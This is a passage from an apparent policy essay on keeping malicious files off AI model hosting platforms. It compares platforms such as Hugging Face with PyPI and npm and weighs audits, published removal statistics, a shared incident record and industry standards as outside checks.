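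PyPI and npm can also attach a signed record that links a package to its public source code. This works less well for models, because the equivalent of source code is the training data and the training run. Many uploaders do not publish their data, and few outsiders could afford to repeat the training.

Such rules can annoy volunteers. In 2022 PyPI announced that it would require two-step login, starting with the most downloaded 1 per cent of projects, and Google offered their maintainers free security keys. One volunteer deleted his popular package and uploaded it again to escape the requirement, which broke other people's software. The requirement was reasonable, since an attacker who took over his account could have harmed many people, but he was unpaid and large companies were benefiting.

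### Checks from outside

Four kinds of outside check could show whether a platform follows its rules.

| Check | Who could enforce it | Cost to small uploaders |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | EU regulators for the largest platforms, big customers for the rest | None directly |
| Published removal statistics | EU regulators, or large customers through contracts | None, unless the platform removes more files to look strict |
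| Common incident record | Platforms and makers of loading software, by blocking listed files | Serious harm to anyone listed by mistake |
| Industry standard | Cloud companies and business customers, by avoiding platforms that fall short | Extra login or signing steps |

Many technology companies already pay for audits. Hugging Face has advertised passing one under SOC 2, a common American scheme for checking a company's security controls, but in July it still had a shared credential with administrator rights across its clusters. In a useful audit, auditors would therefore upload harmless test files, time the platform's response, and check what an attacker could reach from a compromised worker machine.

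EU law requires yearly audits of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide and is probably well below that threshold, although its chief executive, Clément Delangue, hopes to reach 100 million. Until the platform crosses the threshold, customers who pay for private repositories are best placed to demand an audit.

Publishing removal statistics would be cheaper. A November 2025 copy of Hugging Face's list of takedown notices contains 15 notices, dated between June 2022 and July 2024. The senders include Meta, the New York Times and the Pokémon Company, which suggests that many of the notices concerned intellectual property. The list does not cover malware that the company's own scanners found. PyPI, which is run by a non-profit with a tiny security staff, reported that in 2025 it dealt with 66 per cent of malware reports within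 four hours and 92 per cent within a day. Hugging Face can publish such figures too. It should also publish how many removals it reversed, because otherwise removing harmless files would make its record look better. Separate figures for Nvidia's own models would help outsiders judge whether Hugging Face was neutral.

With a shared incident record, platforms wouldn't each have to discover the same malicious file. The Open Source Security Foundation already keeps a public list of malicious packages from PyPI, npm and other registries. A version for models could list each file's hash, what the file does and when each platform removed it. Since a mistaken entry could damage a small uploader's reputation across several sites, a person should confirm each entry, and uploaders need a quick way to dispute one.

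Industry standards address a different weakness. People can move banned files to a more lenient site, as they did when Civitai changed its rules. In 2024 a group at the Open Source Security Foundation worked with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, on principles for package registries that set out four levels of security. A version for model platforms could start with quarantine, accurate scan labels and a private way to report malware.

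Large companies would probably write much of any such standard, and they could afford to meet requirements that a small platform or a hobbyist could not. Stricter identity checks could therefore begin with the most downloaded models, just as PyPI's began with the most downloaded packages. The Welsh university group would then face them only once many people relied on its work, and by then a company using the model might reasonably offer to help.
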